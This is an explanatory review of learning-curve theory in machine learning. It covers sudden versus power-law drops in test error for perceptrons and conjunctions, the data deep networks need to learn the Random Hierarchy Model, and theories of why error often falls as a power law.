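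Their family includes perceptrons in which only k of the N weights are switched on, where k is a vanishing share of N. The critical number of examples is

n* = k·log₂(N/k).

With 100 active weights among a million, this is about 1,329 examples. Even the best method learns almost nothing about which weights are active with fewer examples than that, but it finds almost all of them with slightly more. The same formula applies to pooled medical tests that come back positive if anyone in the pool is infected. If half of the tests are positive, finding 100 infected people among a million also takes about 1,329 tests.

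### Continuous weights

If the weights can take any value, the perceptron's error falls smoothly. Sompolinsky and colleagues found that it eventually falls as 1/n when training error varies smoothly with the weights. A rough calculation also gives a 1/n curve for the yes-or-no perceptron. There are infinitely many rules, so the calculation uses the volume of weight vectors instead of the number of rules. For small ε, the volume with error near ε is roughly proportional to ε^N, and a fraction of about e^(−εn) of that volume fits all n examples. The product of the two is largest at ε = N/n, or 1/α, where α is the number of examples per weight. This peak moves smoothly towards zero as α grows. The calculation overstates the error somewhat. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.625/α for large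 α, so ten examples per weight leave an error of about 6%.

Continuous and ±1 perceptrons differ in how many rules lie close to the teacher. Among continuous perceptrons, the teacher is a single point with no volume, so slightly wrong rules always occupy more volume than it does. Among ±1 perceptrons, the nearest wrong rule has an error of about 0.64/√N, and so few rules lie near the teacher that a number of examples proportional to N eliminates them. The only wrong rules left are much worse, so once those are eliminated too, the error must drop suddenly to zero.

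Test error does not always drop straight to zero when a perceptron's weights are discrete. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1991), in *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, found that if the perceptron returns the weighted sum itself instead of "yes" or "no", and training has little noise, the error can drop suddenly from high to low and then decay exponentially.

Test error can also drop suddenly when the weights are continuous. Benatti and colleagues studied a perceptron with continuous weights whose answer alternates between "yes" and "no" as the weighted sum increases, which divides the inputs into parallel stripes. A learner whose weights point in roughly the right direction still puts most of the stripes in the wrong place, so it does barely better than chance. When the stripes are narrow enough, the error drops suddenly. In one case, the replica method puts the drop at α = 3.21,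 where error falls from 49.999% to about 19% and then declines smoothly. Haussler and colleagues had limited their theory to finite classes, partly because they knew of no natural infinite class whose error didn't follow a power law.

### One class, two targets

Flipping the signs of some weights turns any ±1 teacher into any other, so all of them have the same learning curve. In other classes the curve can depend on the target. Haussler and colleagues show this with conjunctions. Each input has N features, each present or absent with equal probability. A conjunction outputs "yes" when all the features in a chosen subset are present, and "no" otherwise. The class also includes the rules "always yes" and "always no".

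Suppose the true rule is "always yes". A conjunction of i features wrongly answers "no" whenever any of them is absent, so its error is 1 − 2^(−i). Every training example is a "yes" and rules out all conjunctions that include a feature the example lacks. Each example lacks about half of the features, so it roughly halves the number of features that a surviving conjunction can include. With N = 1,024 features, about 512 remain after one example, 256 after two, and one after ten. In general, it takes about log₂N examples to remove them all.

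Test error drops suddenly because all the shells empty at about the same n. There are at most N^i conjunctions of i features, and each survives n examples with probability 2^(−in), so their shell has on average at most (N/2^n)^i survivors. This bound passes 1 at n = log₂N for every i, so the natural scale is n/log₂N rather than n/N. The finite-class bound does not capture this scaling and gives about 1,400 examples when N = 1,024.

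For the worst surviving rule, which names every remaining feature, the average error has an exact formula:

1 − (1 − 2^(−(n+1)))^N.

With 1,024 features, the test error is 86% at 8 examples, 39% at 10 and 1.6% at 15. With 2^20 features, about a million, it takes the same values at 18, 20 and 25 examples. The drop takes the same number of examples but starts later, so it looks steeper relative to the total number needed. It becomes a true jump only as the number of features, N, grows without bound, and only when the number of examples, n, is measured in units of log₂N. For any fixed N, the error formula approaches N·2^(−(n+1)) as n grows, which is an ordinary exponential, as it must be for a finite class.

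Now suppose the true rule is "always no". A conjunction of i features is wrong only on inputs that contain all i, so its error is 2^(−i), and only those inputs can eliminate it. Examples quickly eliminate short conjunctions, but there are very many conjunctions of ten features, and each is wrong on fewer than one input in a thousand. The bound on error falls roughly as (ln α)/α, with α = n/log₂N, which is close to a power law with exponent 1.

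| Average error of the worst surviving rule, N = 1,024 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule "always yes" | 100% | 39% | 0.05% | 0 (10^(−27) or less) | 0 |
| True rule "always no" | 50% | 41% | 25% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

So the class and the input distribution do not determine the shape of the curve, even for a learner that always makes the worst choice. The shape also depends on how the learner chooses among the surviving rules. A learner that returns the shortest consistent conjunction, counting "always yes" as the shortest, makes no errors on the first target from the start. On the second target, most surviving conjunctions include about half of the 1,024 features and are almost never wrong, so a learner that picks one at random has an error near zero at every n. The error follows the slow power law only when the learner chooses badly, whether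 by chance or by design.

### Noise, finite size and real data

The jump can disappear from the bound when even the best available rule makes a few errors. Haussler and colleagues left the teacher, and every perceptron close to it, out of the ±1 class. The task is then agnostic, so examples eliminate rules more slowly, and the bound falls smoothly if the best remaining rule has an error above about 1.2%. For a rule that is wrong 25% of the time, an error floor of 1.2% lowers the guaranteed energy per example from 0.29 to 0.16. When the inputs are noisy instead, the jump disappears from the bound at an error floor of about 2%. The actual curves may behave differently. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby warned in 1992 that approximations which work well for realizable tasks generally fail to predict the shape of the curve for agnostic ones.

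Applying the theory also requires the size of each shell, which depends on the input distribution and usually on the target, both normally unknown. *Computable Shell Decomposition Bounds* (Langford and McAllester, 2004) replaces true errors with training errors, which a learner can observe, and uses the number of rules at each level. The resulting bound is still valid and usually much tighter than the finite-class bound, but it is weaker than one based on the true shells because chance spreads the training errors out. On 100 examples, rules with a true error of 50% commonly have training errors anywhere from 40% to 60%, and in a huge class some will have far lower ones. Counting the rules at each level is also rarely practical for a large class.

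Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, made such a count for small image-recognition networks with weights of ±1. They used a sampling method from physics to estimate the relative numbers of networks that fit all the training images and reach each level of test accuracy. For a network with about 76,000 weights learning to read handwritten digits, the most common test error among networks that fit the data fell steadily, with no jump, from 72% with 30 training images to 33% with 300 and 25% with 600. But 600 images are less than 0.01 examples per weight, so this experiment cannot show whether a transition would occur at the ratios where the perceptron has one.

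Pakman and colleagues also trained the same network by gradient descent, and its test error was much lower, at 41%, 17% and 12%. Counting shells applies to a rule drawn at random from the version space, and a trained network is not a random draw. In their experiments, the gap in test error between random and trained networks mostly narrowed with more data. For this network, it fell from 30 percentage points at 30 images to 13.5 at 600.

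## How many examples does a deep network need to learn layered rules?

Counting the rules consistent with the training data does not predict the test error of a network trained by gradient descent. Cagnetta and colleagues instead invented a classification task whose structure depends on a few adjustable numbers, trained ordinary networks on it, and looked for a formula for the number of examples those networks needed.

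Deep networks learn from far less data than general arguments suggest they need. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, explains why this is puzzling. If a learner knows only that the answer cannot change faster than some fixed rate as the input changes, its error falls as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of independent directions in which inputs vary. For ImageNet, a collection of about ten million photographs, researchers put d at around 50. Halving the error would then take 2^50, or about 10^15, times as much data. Networks do learn to classify these photographs, so the task must have some structure that they exploit. A popular guess is that the structure is layered. For example, a dog consists of a head and limbs, the head consists of eyes, nose and mouth, and those consist of edges and textures.

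### Building inputs from labels

The Random Hierarchy Model turns this guess into a recipe for artificial data. The recipe starts with one of c equally likely labels and replaces it with one of the m groups of s symbols that belong to that label. It then replaces each symbol with one of that symbol's m groups of s lower-level symbols, and continues until it has applied L layers of rules. The network is given only the bottom row of s^L symbols and has to recover the label. Cagnetta and colleagues use the term "synonyms" for groups that come from the same symbol.

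Each layer has a vocabulary of v symbols. The experimenter draws the rules at random once per task, with the condition that no group belongs to two symbols. This condition makes the task realizable, because every input has exactly one possible label. Without a condition like this, randomly drawn rules would typically make the symbols in an input almost independent of one another, as *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) points out, and the data would carry hardly any trace of the layers for a network to learn from.

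A tiny instance has two labels, two layers, groups of two, two synonyms per symbol and three symbols per layer:

- Label 1 becomes AB or AC. Label 2 becomes BC or AA.
- A becomes xy or zz. B becomes xx or yz. C becomes zx or yy.

For example, label 1 can become AB, and then A can become zz and B can become yz, which gives the input zzyz. There are two choices of pair for each label and two for each symbol in that pair, so each label has eight inputs and the whole task has 16. Grouping the inputs by their first two letters gives the following counts.

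| First pair | Comes from | Inputs with label 1 | Inputs with label 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy | A | 4 | 2 |
| zz | A | 4 | 2 |
| xx | B | 0 | 2 |
| yz | B | 0 | 2 |

A learner that had never seen the rules could notice that xy and zz go with the labels in the same proportions, and that xx and yz share a different pattern, which suggests which pairs are synonyms. The second pair of the input gives the same kind of evidence about C, which goes with each label half the time. After replacing each pair with its symbol, the learner has four strings to sort, AB, AC, BC and AA, instead of 16.

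In general, the number of possible inputs is

c·m^((s^L − 1)/(s − 1)).

The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the input length, s^L, so a learner that had to see most of them would soon need an impossible amount of data.

### Flat, then falling

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to every patch of the input. The networks had one layer for each layer of rules, plus an output layer, and each layer took in exactly one group of s symbols at a time. They were wide enough that extra width no longer helped. Each result is an average over ten random draws of the rules and of the network's starting weights.

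The test error stayed high as n grew, then fell steeply to almost zero. The sample complexity, measured at a tenth of the chance level, followed

n* ≈ c·m^L.

The formula held when they varied the number of layers, synonyms and classes, and vocabulary size had no independent effect.

With groups of two, three layers of rules, and eight each of classes, synonyms and symbols (s = 2, L = 3, c = m = v = 8), each input is eight symbols long. There are 8^8, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The formula gives 8·8³ = 4,096 examples, or 0.024% of the total. The next table varies only the number of layers.

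| Layers of rules, L | Input length | Possible inputs | c·m^L | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 64 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 | 0.024% |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 32,768 | 0.00000001% |

With one layer, the label of each pair is arbitrary, so the learner has to see every pair. Each further layer squares the number of possible inputs but multiplies the number of training examples needed by only eight. Since each further layer also doubles the input length, the number of examples needed grows as the cube of the length.

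Networks with only two layers did not benefit in this way. On tasks with L = 2, the number of examples they needed rose in proportion to the number of possible inputs, even for the looser target of 0.7 times the chance level. The published two-layer experiments stop at L = 2, but if the same holds for L = 3, needing 1% of the possible inputs would mean 168,000 examples in the task above.

Deep networks can learn the task without matching its structure. Fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from the whole layer below, learned it with about 2^L times as much data as matched networks when s = 2, or about 33,000 examples for L = 3. Increasing their depth to six layers hardly changed the curve.

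### Where c·m^L comes from

We can derive the formula by finding when the counts in a table like the one for the tiny instance become reliable. In the task with L = 3, if the first pair of the input were unrelated to the label, each possible pair would have each label 1/c of the time, or 12.5%. Because the rules are random, the true shares deviate from this, and the typical size of the deviation is the signal.

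Getting from a label to the first pair takes L choices among m options, so there are m^L = 512 routes. They lead to m·v = 64 different pairs, so each pair has eight routes on average. If the choices were independent, the actual number would vary around eight by about √8, or 35% of the average. A typical pair therefore goes with a given label about 8% or 17% of the time instead of 12.5%.

A learner has only n examples from which to estimate these shares. There are c·m·v combinations of label and pair, here 512, and each turns up about n/(cmv) times. A count of that size also varies by about its square root, and this is the sampling noise. Relative to the averages, signal and noise are equal when

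√(mv/m^L) = √(cmv/n), which gives n = c·m^L.

The vocabulary size cancels because a larger vocabulary spreads both the routes and the examples over more pairs. With 400 examples, most combinations have occurred once or never, and the relative noise is about 113%. With 4,096 examples, each combination has occurred about eight times and the noise is 35%, which equals the signal. With 40,000, the noise falls to 11%. Cagnetta and colleagues also calculated the signal without assuming independent choices, and found the same threshold when c and m are large.

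### From correlations to layers

To see why a network uses these correlations to identify synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues examined a simplified case. Their network receives one position of the input, has a separate weight from each possible group to each hidden unit, and starts with all those weights equal. A single step of gradient descent then changes a group's weights according to how often that group occurred with each label, compared with its average over all labels. Apart from sampling noise, synonyms all occur equally often with any given label, so training on labels alone changes their weights by the same amount and makes the hidden units respond to them in the same way.

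Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, explain that once a network has identified the bottom-level synonyms, the remaining task has only L − 1 layers. In the example, this easier task requires 8·8² = 512 examples, and the training set already has eight times as many. The bottom layer therefore determines how many examples are needed, and the network learns the other layers at the same n. This helps to explain why the error falls steeply instead of in L separate stages.

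Cagnetta and colleagues checked this account in fully trained deep networks. They replaced the groups in a test input with random synonyms and measured how much a given layer's activity changed, relative to how much it typically differs between two unrelated inputs. This ratio is near 0 if the swap barely affects the layer and near 1 if it changes the activity as much as replacing the whole input would.

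The second layer's sensitivity to these swaps starts high and falls towards zero as n grows. Tasks with different vocabularies and numbers of layers give different curves, but the curves nearly coincide when n is divided by c·m^L. The first layer generally can't ignore the swaps, because a single weighted sum has too few weights. With eight symbols and eight synonyms each, it would have to meet 56 conditions with 16 weights. In the network trained on the three-layer task, layers from the second onward become insensitive to bottom-level swaps, and layers from the third onward become insensitive to swaps one level up. These changes all happen at about the same training-set size.

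### Two ways to make a deep network fail

The error and the sensitivity fall together, but this does not prove that one causes the other or that either depends on correlations. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore ran a control experiment without the correlations. They kept the layers and the number of synonyms but chose the rules so that, at every level, each group occurs equally often with every label. The input still determines the label, but counting single groups gives no information about it. Deep convolutional networks matched to the task stayed near chance even when trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs, particularly when the vocabulary had more than two symbols. The simplest case of this altered model is the parity task, which is to determine whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones.

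So layers alone do not make a task easy, and a theoretical result supports this. Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, studied trees of rules applied to independent inputs. If every rule is far enough from a simple weighted sum, the output becomes extremely sensitive to small random changes in the input as the tree gets deeper. They use this sensitivity to derive a lower limit on the number of examples that gradient descent needs in fully connected networks.

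The other control kept the original rules but used lazy training, in which a network's internal features barely change. At small n, the lazy networks had the same test error as normally trained ones. Both did somewhat better than chance because both can pick up correlations between groups and labels. As n grew, the normal networks' error fell to near zero, but the lazy networks' error stayed well above zero even when n approached the number of possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues attribute the difference to the lazy networks' inability to build one layer of features on top of another.

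### Fewer examples with clustering

A different learner can do better than c·m^L on the same tasks. Cagnetta and colleagues trained a network one layer at a time, with a single gradient step per layer. After each step, a standard clustering algorithm sorted the groups into sets with similar internal codes, and each set became one symbol for the next layer. This method needs about

√c·m^L

examples, or about 1,450 in the three-layer task. It compares whole lists of label frequencies, with c entries for each group. Adding up over the c labels multiplies the signal by c but the random fluctuations only by √c, so synonyms become recognisable earlier. In tests with L = 3, the learning curves for different vocabularies coincided better under this formula than under c·m^L. Whether ordinary training of all layers together could be equally economical is an open question.

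Even this is probably far more than an unlimited learner would need. In the three-layer task, each layer of rules sorts 64 pairs into eight sets of eight. Specifying all three layers takes about 490 bits, ignoring the names of the hidden symbols. Each label has eight possible values and supplies at most three bits, so no method could be sure of identifying the rules from fewer than about 160 examples.

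| Learner, for s = 2, L = 3, c = m = v = 8 | Approximate examples needed |
|---|---|
| Any method (minimum from counting bits) | 160 |
| One layer at a time, with clustering | 1,450 |
| Deep convolutional network | 4,100 |
| Deep fully connected network | 33,000 |

Except for the first row, these figures come from scaling formulas that omit constant factors, so they are accurate only to within a small multiple. They still differ enough to show that c·m^L is specific to a kind of network as well as to a task.

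### The 2026 proof

The derivation of c·m^L gives the number of examples at which synonyms become detectable, but it does not prove that a deep network trained by gradient descent will learn the task from that many. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a suitable deep network can learn the task from O(m^((1+o(1))L)) examples, where o(1) shrinks to zero as the tasks grow.

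Their network learns one layer at a time from the bottom up, with a fresh set of examples for each. Each layer is trained to predict the label from only the first group on its level. This is a least-squares problem with a single best solution, so gradient descent cannot get stuck. The output for each group approximates its list of label probabilities, and synonyms receive nearly the same list. Fixed random sine and cosine functions convert the lists into new codes. These codes keep nearly equal lists close together but make clearly different ones nearly perpendicular, so the next layer can easily tell them apart. The hard part is to show that small errors do not build up from layer to layer. They stay under control because the accuracy that one layer requires of the layer below increases only logarithmically with its own target accuracy. Each layer needs about m times as many examples as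 the one above it, so the bottom layer uses most of the examples.

The theorem assumes that the network's designer knows the group size s. It also assumes that the rules are unambiguous and equally likely, that every group occurs reasonably often in the first position, and that groups that are not synonyms have label probabilities that differ by a minimum amount. Ren and colleagues show that random rules very probably meet the last condition if the first symbols at each level are equally common and m and v grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length.

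The bound also multiplies m^L by other factors, including v²·m²·s·L. In the three-layer task, multiplying m^L by these factors alone gives 12.6 million examples, or three quarters of all possible inputs, before any constants. The proof supports the scaling for very large tasks, where m^L outgrows the other factors, but the bound is too loose to test the figure of 4,096. The proof also doesn't cover training all layers at once, which is the usual practice. It settles only half of the conjecture about depth, because the claim that shallow networks need exponentially more data still rests on experiments and informal arguments.

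The network in this proof receives only inputs and labels. Ren and colleagues contrast this with Daniely's *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026), which also proves that deep networks can learn layered tasks but gives the training algorithm the correct intermediate results. Those results would make the Random Hierarchy Model easy to learn, because a learner could read each rule directly from them.

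### Blanks and sentences of varying length

In the original model, every symbol matters and has a fixed place. But a photograph of a dog still shows a dog if the ears move slightly, and much of the picture may be irrelevant. Tomasini and Wyart therefore added blanks to the model. At each level, they placed every informative symbol at random in a block with s₀ blank positions, and each blank produces only blanks at the levels below. With s₀ = 1, an input of the three-layer task grows from eight positions to 64, of which 56 are blank.

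They found that convolutional networks then need a number of examples proportional to

(s₀ + 1)²·c·m^L.

One blank per symbol thus multiplies the number of training examples needed by about four, however many layers there are. In networks that learn separate weights for each position, the factor is (s₀ + 1)^L, which is eight for one blank per symbol and three layers. Tomasini and Wyart attribute this second factor to each weight receiving an informative symbol in only a fraction (s₀ + 1)^(−L) of the examples. They have no explanation for the square in the first factor, (s₀ + 1)². Several standard image-recognition networks also became insensitive to synonym swaps and small shifts at the same training-set size at which they learned the task.

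Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, removed the fixed group size. In their version, a symbol may become either two or three lower-level symbols, so the learner no longer knows where one group ends and the next begins. A string such as xyz may be a single group of three, or a pair followed by the beginning of another group. If each symbol has m₂ possible pairs and m₃ possible triples, and pairs make up a share p₂ of the replacements, they predict that a deep network needs about

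(2/p₂²)^(L−1)·v·m₃·m₂^(L−1)

examples. As before, this is the point at which correlations between groups and labels rise above the sampling noise, and triples set the limit because there are more of them. When pairs and triples are equally common, the first factor alone multiplies the requirement by eight for every extra layer. The loss curves of convolutional networks with different vocabularies coincided after division by the predicted n. So did those of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in the cases tested. When many strings had more than one possible label, the test loss levelled off at the error floor that Parley and colleagues had calculated from the rules.

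Their prediction comes from an explicit algorithm that infers the rules from correlations. The researchers conjecture that networks do something similar. The experiments are consistent with this, but the researchers do not derive it from gradient descent. The sentences they study also all have the same number of layers, whereas English sentences vary in depth because clauses can contain other clauses.

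### From the model to photographs

Cagnetta and colleagues applied their formula to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With three layers and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature, c·m^L gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, and they note that modern networks need a comparable number. This match is weak evidence for the model, because nobody has counted the layers or synonyms in photographs, so both inputs are guesses, and the range is so wide that the real number could easily fall within it by chance. With two layers the formula gives 250 to 2,250 examples, and with four it gives about 6,000 to 500,000.

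A more direct test would be to swap synonymous parts in real photographs and check whether networks stop reacting to the swaps at the same training-set size where they learn to classify. Tomasini and Wyart wrote in 2024 that no procedure for this existed. They suggested using image generators to change a picture's details while preserving its larger features.

The model's learning curve also differs from the power laws that Hestness and colleagues found in image recognition, because its test error stays high and then falls steeply. Some of the difference may come from assumptions such as making all rules equally likely, which *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) says keep the model analytically tractable. In photographs, some versions of a feature are much more common than others. Cagnetta and colleagues expected unequal frequencies to produce several characteristic training-set sizes instead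 of one, and *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) links the exponent of a power-law learning curve to how unequal the frequencies are. The original model also has no errors in its rules, so its labels have no noise and its error floor is zero.

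## Why does test error so often fall as a power law?

Suppose a task calls for many separate skills. Half of all inputs require the first skill, a quarter the second, an eighth the third, and so on. A network learns the first skill suddenly at 4 training examples and needs four times as many for each further skill. It therefore learns the jth skill at n = 4^j examples, which leaves an error of 2^(−j), or n^(−1/2). Although each skill is learned suddenly, the total error follows a power law because its steps are evenly spaced when both axes are logarithmic. If the transitions all came at similar training-set sizes, as they do for the equally frequent rules of the Random Hierarchy Model, the total error would drop suddenly too.

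Several theories of learning curves are versions of this idea and try to explain exponents that simpler models don't produce. Hutter (2021) points out in *Learning Curve Theory* that once examples outnumber parameters, a model with a fixed number of parameters normally has an exponent of 0.5 or 1, depending on the penalty. Hestness and colleagues measured smaller exponents in deep networks. Hutter conjectures that such small exponents require data of unbounded complexity, so that something always remains to be learned, and he built the simplest model he could with this property.

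### Memorising a list of items

Each input in Hutter's model is a single item, such as a word, from an infinite list. Item k turns up with probability f_k and always has the same label. The learner stores every item it sees together with its label, so it goes wrong only on items that are missing from its training set. The next test input is item k with probability f_k, and all n training examples have missed that item with probability (1 − f_k)^n. The test error is therefore

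Σ f_k·(1 − f_k)^n,

where the sum runs over all items. Each term is the exponential curve of one rare input. The learner's hypothesis class contains every possible labelling of the list, and for that class the theory of universal rates promises only that error may fall arbitrarily slowly. Fixing the frequencies f_k picks out one definite curve.

If the list has K equally frequent items, every term decays at the same rate, and the error after n examples is (1 − 1/K)^n, or about e^(−n/K). With K = 1,000, the error is 37% after 1,000 examples and 0.0045% after 10,000.

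Now let frequency fall with rank as a power law, f_k ∝ k^(−(1+a)), where a is a positive number. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow roughly this pattern, which is called Zipf's law. After n examples, the learner has probably seen any item with a frequency well above 1/n and has probably missed any item with a frequency well below it. The boundary lies at the rank where f_k = 1/n, which grows as n^(1/(1+a)). The items beyond rank k have a total frequency proportional to k^(−a). Putting the boundary rank into this expression gives

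error ∝ n^(−a/(1+a)).

For a = 1, the frequencies are 0.608/k². With 10,000 examples, the boundary is at item 78, and the items beyond it make up 0.78% of inputs. The full sum gives 0.69%. Novikov derives a formula for the constant, and it puts the whole curve at about 0.69/√n.

| Test error | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equally frequent items | 90% | 37% | 0.0045% | 3.5 × 10^(−42)% |
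| Frequencies 0.608/k² | 6.9% | 2.2% | 0.69% | 0.22% |

The learner of unequal items does better at first, because a few common items cover most inputs. From about 4,600 examples onward it does worse, because it keeps meeting rare items for the first time. Error falls much more slowly when a is smaller. At a = 0.1 the exponent is 1/11, and halving the error takes 2,048 times as much data.

A real learner may need to see an item several times before getting it right. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Effective Frontiers* that requiring a fixed number of sightings instead of one leaves the exponent unchanged. If an item needs ten sightings, the boundary at any n is roughly where it would be with a tenth of the data if only one were needed, so the curve shifts right without changing slope.

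Even when item frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls only as 1/n. Hutter also shows that whenever infinitely many items have non-zero frequency, the error is at least some constant times 1/n at infinitely many n. An exponential curve in this model therefore requires a finite list of items, and even a finite list can give a curve close to a power law over a wide range of n. Hutter took the first 20,469 words of a book, in which more than half of the distinct words appear only once, and calculated the learning curve for a task that assigns each word a class. The curve was close to a power law at moderate n, then bent downward because the number of distinct words was finite.

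Averaging can also hide an exponential fall in error. Some plots show the average of all errors made so far as the training set grows. For the 1,000 equally frequent items, that running average is still 10% at n = 10,000, although the error at that point is only 0.0045%. The running average falls as 1/n because it still includes the early mistakes.

### Skills that carry over to new inputs

Hutter's learner cannot handle inputs it has never seen, but networks are trained to handle new ones. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) replace memorised items with skills, such as adding two numbers, which helps with sums that never appeared in the training data. They assume that a network either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most frequently needed skills first, and that the kth most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)).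 If every skill takes the same number of relevant examples to learn, the exponent is again a/(1+a).

They tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Every input contains 100 random bits and a marker that identifies the subtask. The label indicates whether the number of ones among three particular bits, fixed for each subtask, is odd or even. The frequency of subtask k is proportional to k^(−1.4), so a = 0.4 and the predicted exponent is 0.29. The most common subtask makes up about a third of the data, and the rarest about one example in 17,000. If every subtask needs equally many examples of its own, the 500 transitions are spread over a 6,000-fold range of n.

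Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 10,000 to 5 million examples. Average test loss fell smoothly as a power law, while the loss on single subtasks stayed level and then dropped, roughly in order from the most to the least frequent subtask. This confirms that the mechanism can work in a trained network, but they had built the separate skills and their frequencies into the data.

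The pattern is less clear in natural text. When Michaud and colleagues compared language models of different sizes, the loss on some words dropped at one size, but the loss on most words dropped at several. They suggest that most predictions draw on many skills at once. That interpretation makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a gradual curve for a single word could come from many small skills or from no discrete skills at all. These comparisons also varied model size rather than n.

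### Layered rules with unequal frequencies

The deep networks of the previous section had one transition because all the rules at a given level were equally common. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart made the rules in one layer of the Random Hierarchy Model unequally common. Each symbol still has m possible groups, but it produces its k-th group with frequency f_k ∝ k^(−(1+a)).

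A network can identify a group once the group's correlation with the label stands out from sampling noise. The correlation is proportional to f_k and the noise to √(f_k/n), so rare groups take longer. With as many labels as symbols, v of each, and unequal frequencies in the bottom layer, the k-th group becomes recognisable at about

n_k = v·m^(L−1)/f_k.

If all frequencies are 1/m, this returns the single threshold v·m^L. If they differ, there are m thresholds. An input contains s^(L−1) bottom-level groups, and Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart assume that the network classifies it correctly only if it can recognise all of them. The test error is then

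1 − (total frequency of the recognisable groups)^(s^(L−1)).

When n is well above v·m^(L−1) and many groups are still left to learn, this is roughly

s^(L−1)·(n/(v·m^(L−1)))^(−a/(1+a)),

apart from a constant of order one.

With v = m = 25, groups of two, two layers and a = 1, v·m^(L−1) = 625 and the approximation becomes 2·(n/625)^(−1/2). It cannot hold at n = 625, where it would give an error of 200%. The most common group has a frequency of 62%, so the network first recognises it at about 1,000 examples. The network needs about 627,000 examples to recognise the rarest group.

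| n | Recognisable groups per symbol, out of 25 | Test error from the full formula | 2·(n/625)^(−1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 61% | 112% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 28% | 50% |
| 40,000 | 6 | 14% | 25% |
| 160,000 | 12 | 5% | 12.5% |
| 640,000 | 25 | 0 | 6.3% |

The values in both columns halve as the data quadruple from 10,000 to 40,000 examples, as expected for an exponent of 0.5. The approximation is too high by a factor of about two in this range, and it fails completely once the network has learned all the rules. With equal frequencies, the error would drop steeply around v·m^L = 15,625 examples. When they are unequal, the error starts to fall much earlier, at about 1,000 examples, but is still 28% at 15,625.

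Convolutional networks trained on this task, with several values of a, followed the full formula closely. Dividing n by v·m^(L−1) made the learning curves for different vocabularies coincide. So the layers determine how long the curve stays high, and the frequencies determine its slope afterwards. Each additional layer multiplies the delay by m, so a third layer here would delay the power law from about 625 to about 15,625 examples without changing its exponent.

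Moving the unequal frequencies from the bottom layer to the top gave similar curves. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart expect the same exponent when all layers have unequal frequencies, but their calculations and experiments cover only one such layer at a time. Their result also applies only to classification, because the frequencies no longer set the exponent when a network predicts the next symbol instead.

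### Learning the largest components first

Kernel regression offers a different explanation, which doesn't depend on how often anything occurs. It predicts a value for a new input by comparing that input with the training examples, using a fixed measure of similarity called a kernel. Any kernel splits a target function into components, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the kernel weights it.

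Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, calculated a separate learning curve for each component. Each additional example removes a larger fraction of the error in components with large eigenvalues, so the method learns these first. Lavie and colleagues illustrate this with polynomials. Under the usual scaling, the method fits the data with low-degree terms and uses high-degree terms only for what is left over.

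A model can learn the components of a target function in widely separated stages. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions, learning the linear part takes on the order of 100 examples, the quadratic part 10,000 and the cubic part a million. The stages become fully distinct only as the dimension grows without bound.

If the eigenvalues instead decline steadily, the total curve is smooth. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, consider eigenvalues λ_i = i^(−(1+a)) and a target that combines the kernel's features with random weights. The test loss then falls as

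n^(−a).

This exponent is a, although the same list of numbers gave a/(1+a) in Hutter's model. The exponents differ because most examples in Hutter's model repeat an item the learner already knows, so n examples cover only about n^(1/(1+a)) items. In noise-free kernel regression, every example adds a new equation, and n equations are enough to determine roughly the n largest components. At a = 1, quadrupling the data halves the error in Hutter's model and cuts the kernel regression loss to a quarter.

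The kernel account applies to very wide neural networks in the lazy regime. Bordelon and colleagues confirmed their predictions on artificial data and handwritten digits. But lazy networks never learned the Random Hierarchy Model well, and Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart doubt that kernel theories can explain the success of modern networks. A fixed kernel may still describe a network's learning curve on tasks where changing its features helps the network little.

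### The distance to the nearest example

Photographs have thousands of pixels, but most combinations of pixel values look like static. Natural images may lie close to a curved surface whose number of independent directions, d, is far smaller than the number of pixels. If a network interpolates smoothly between training examples, its error on a new input depends on how far that input is from the nearest training example.

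On a flat sheet, halving the typical distance between points takes four times as many points. On a d-dimensional surface it takes 2^d times as many, so the distance to the nearest example falls as n^(−1/d). The general rate of n^(−1/d) from the previous section comes from this distance. Bahri and colleagues argue that the test loss usually falls faster when the target is smooth. An accurate approximation by straight pieces is off by an amount proportional to the square of the distance, and a squared penalty turns this into the fourth power. The loss then falls as

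n^(−4/d),

or faster. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, had predicted the same exponent for the number of parameters when data are plentiful.

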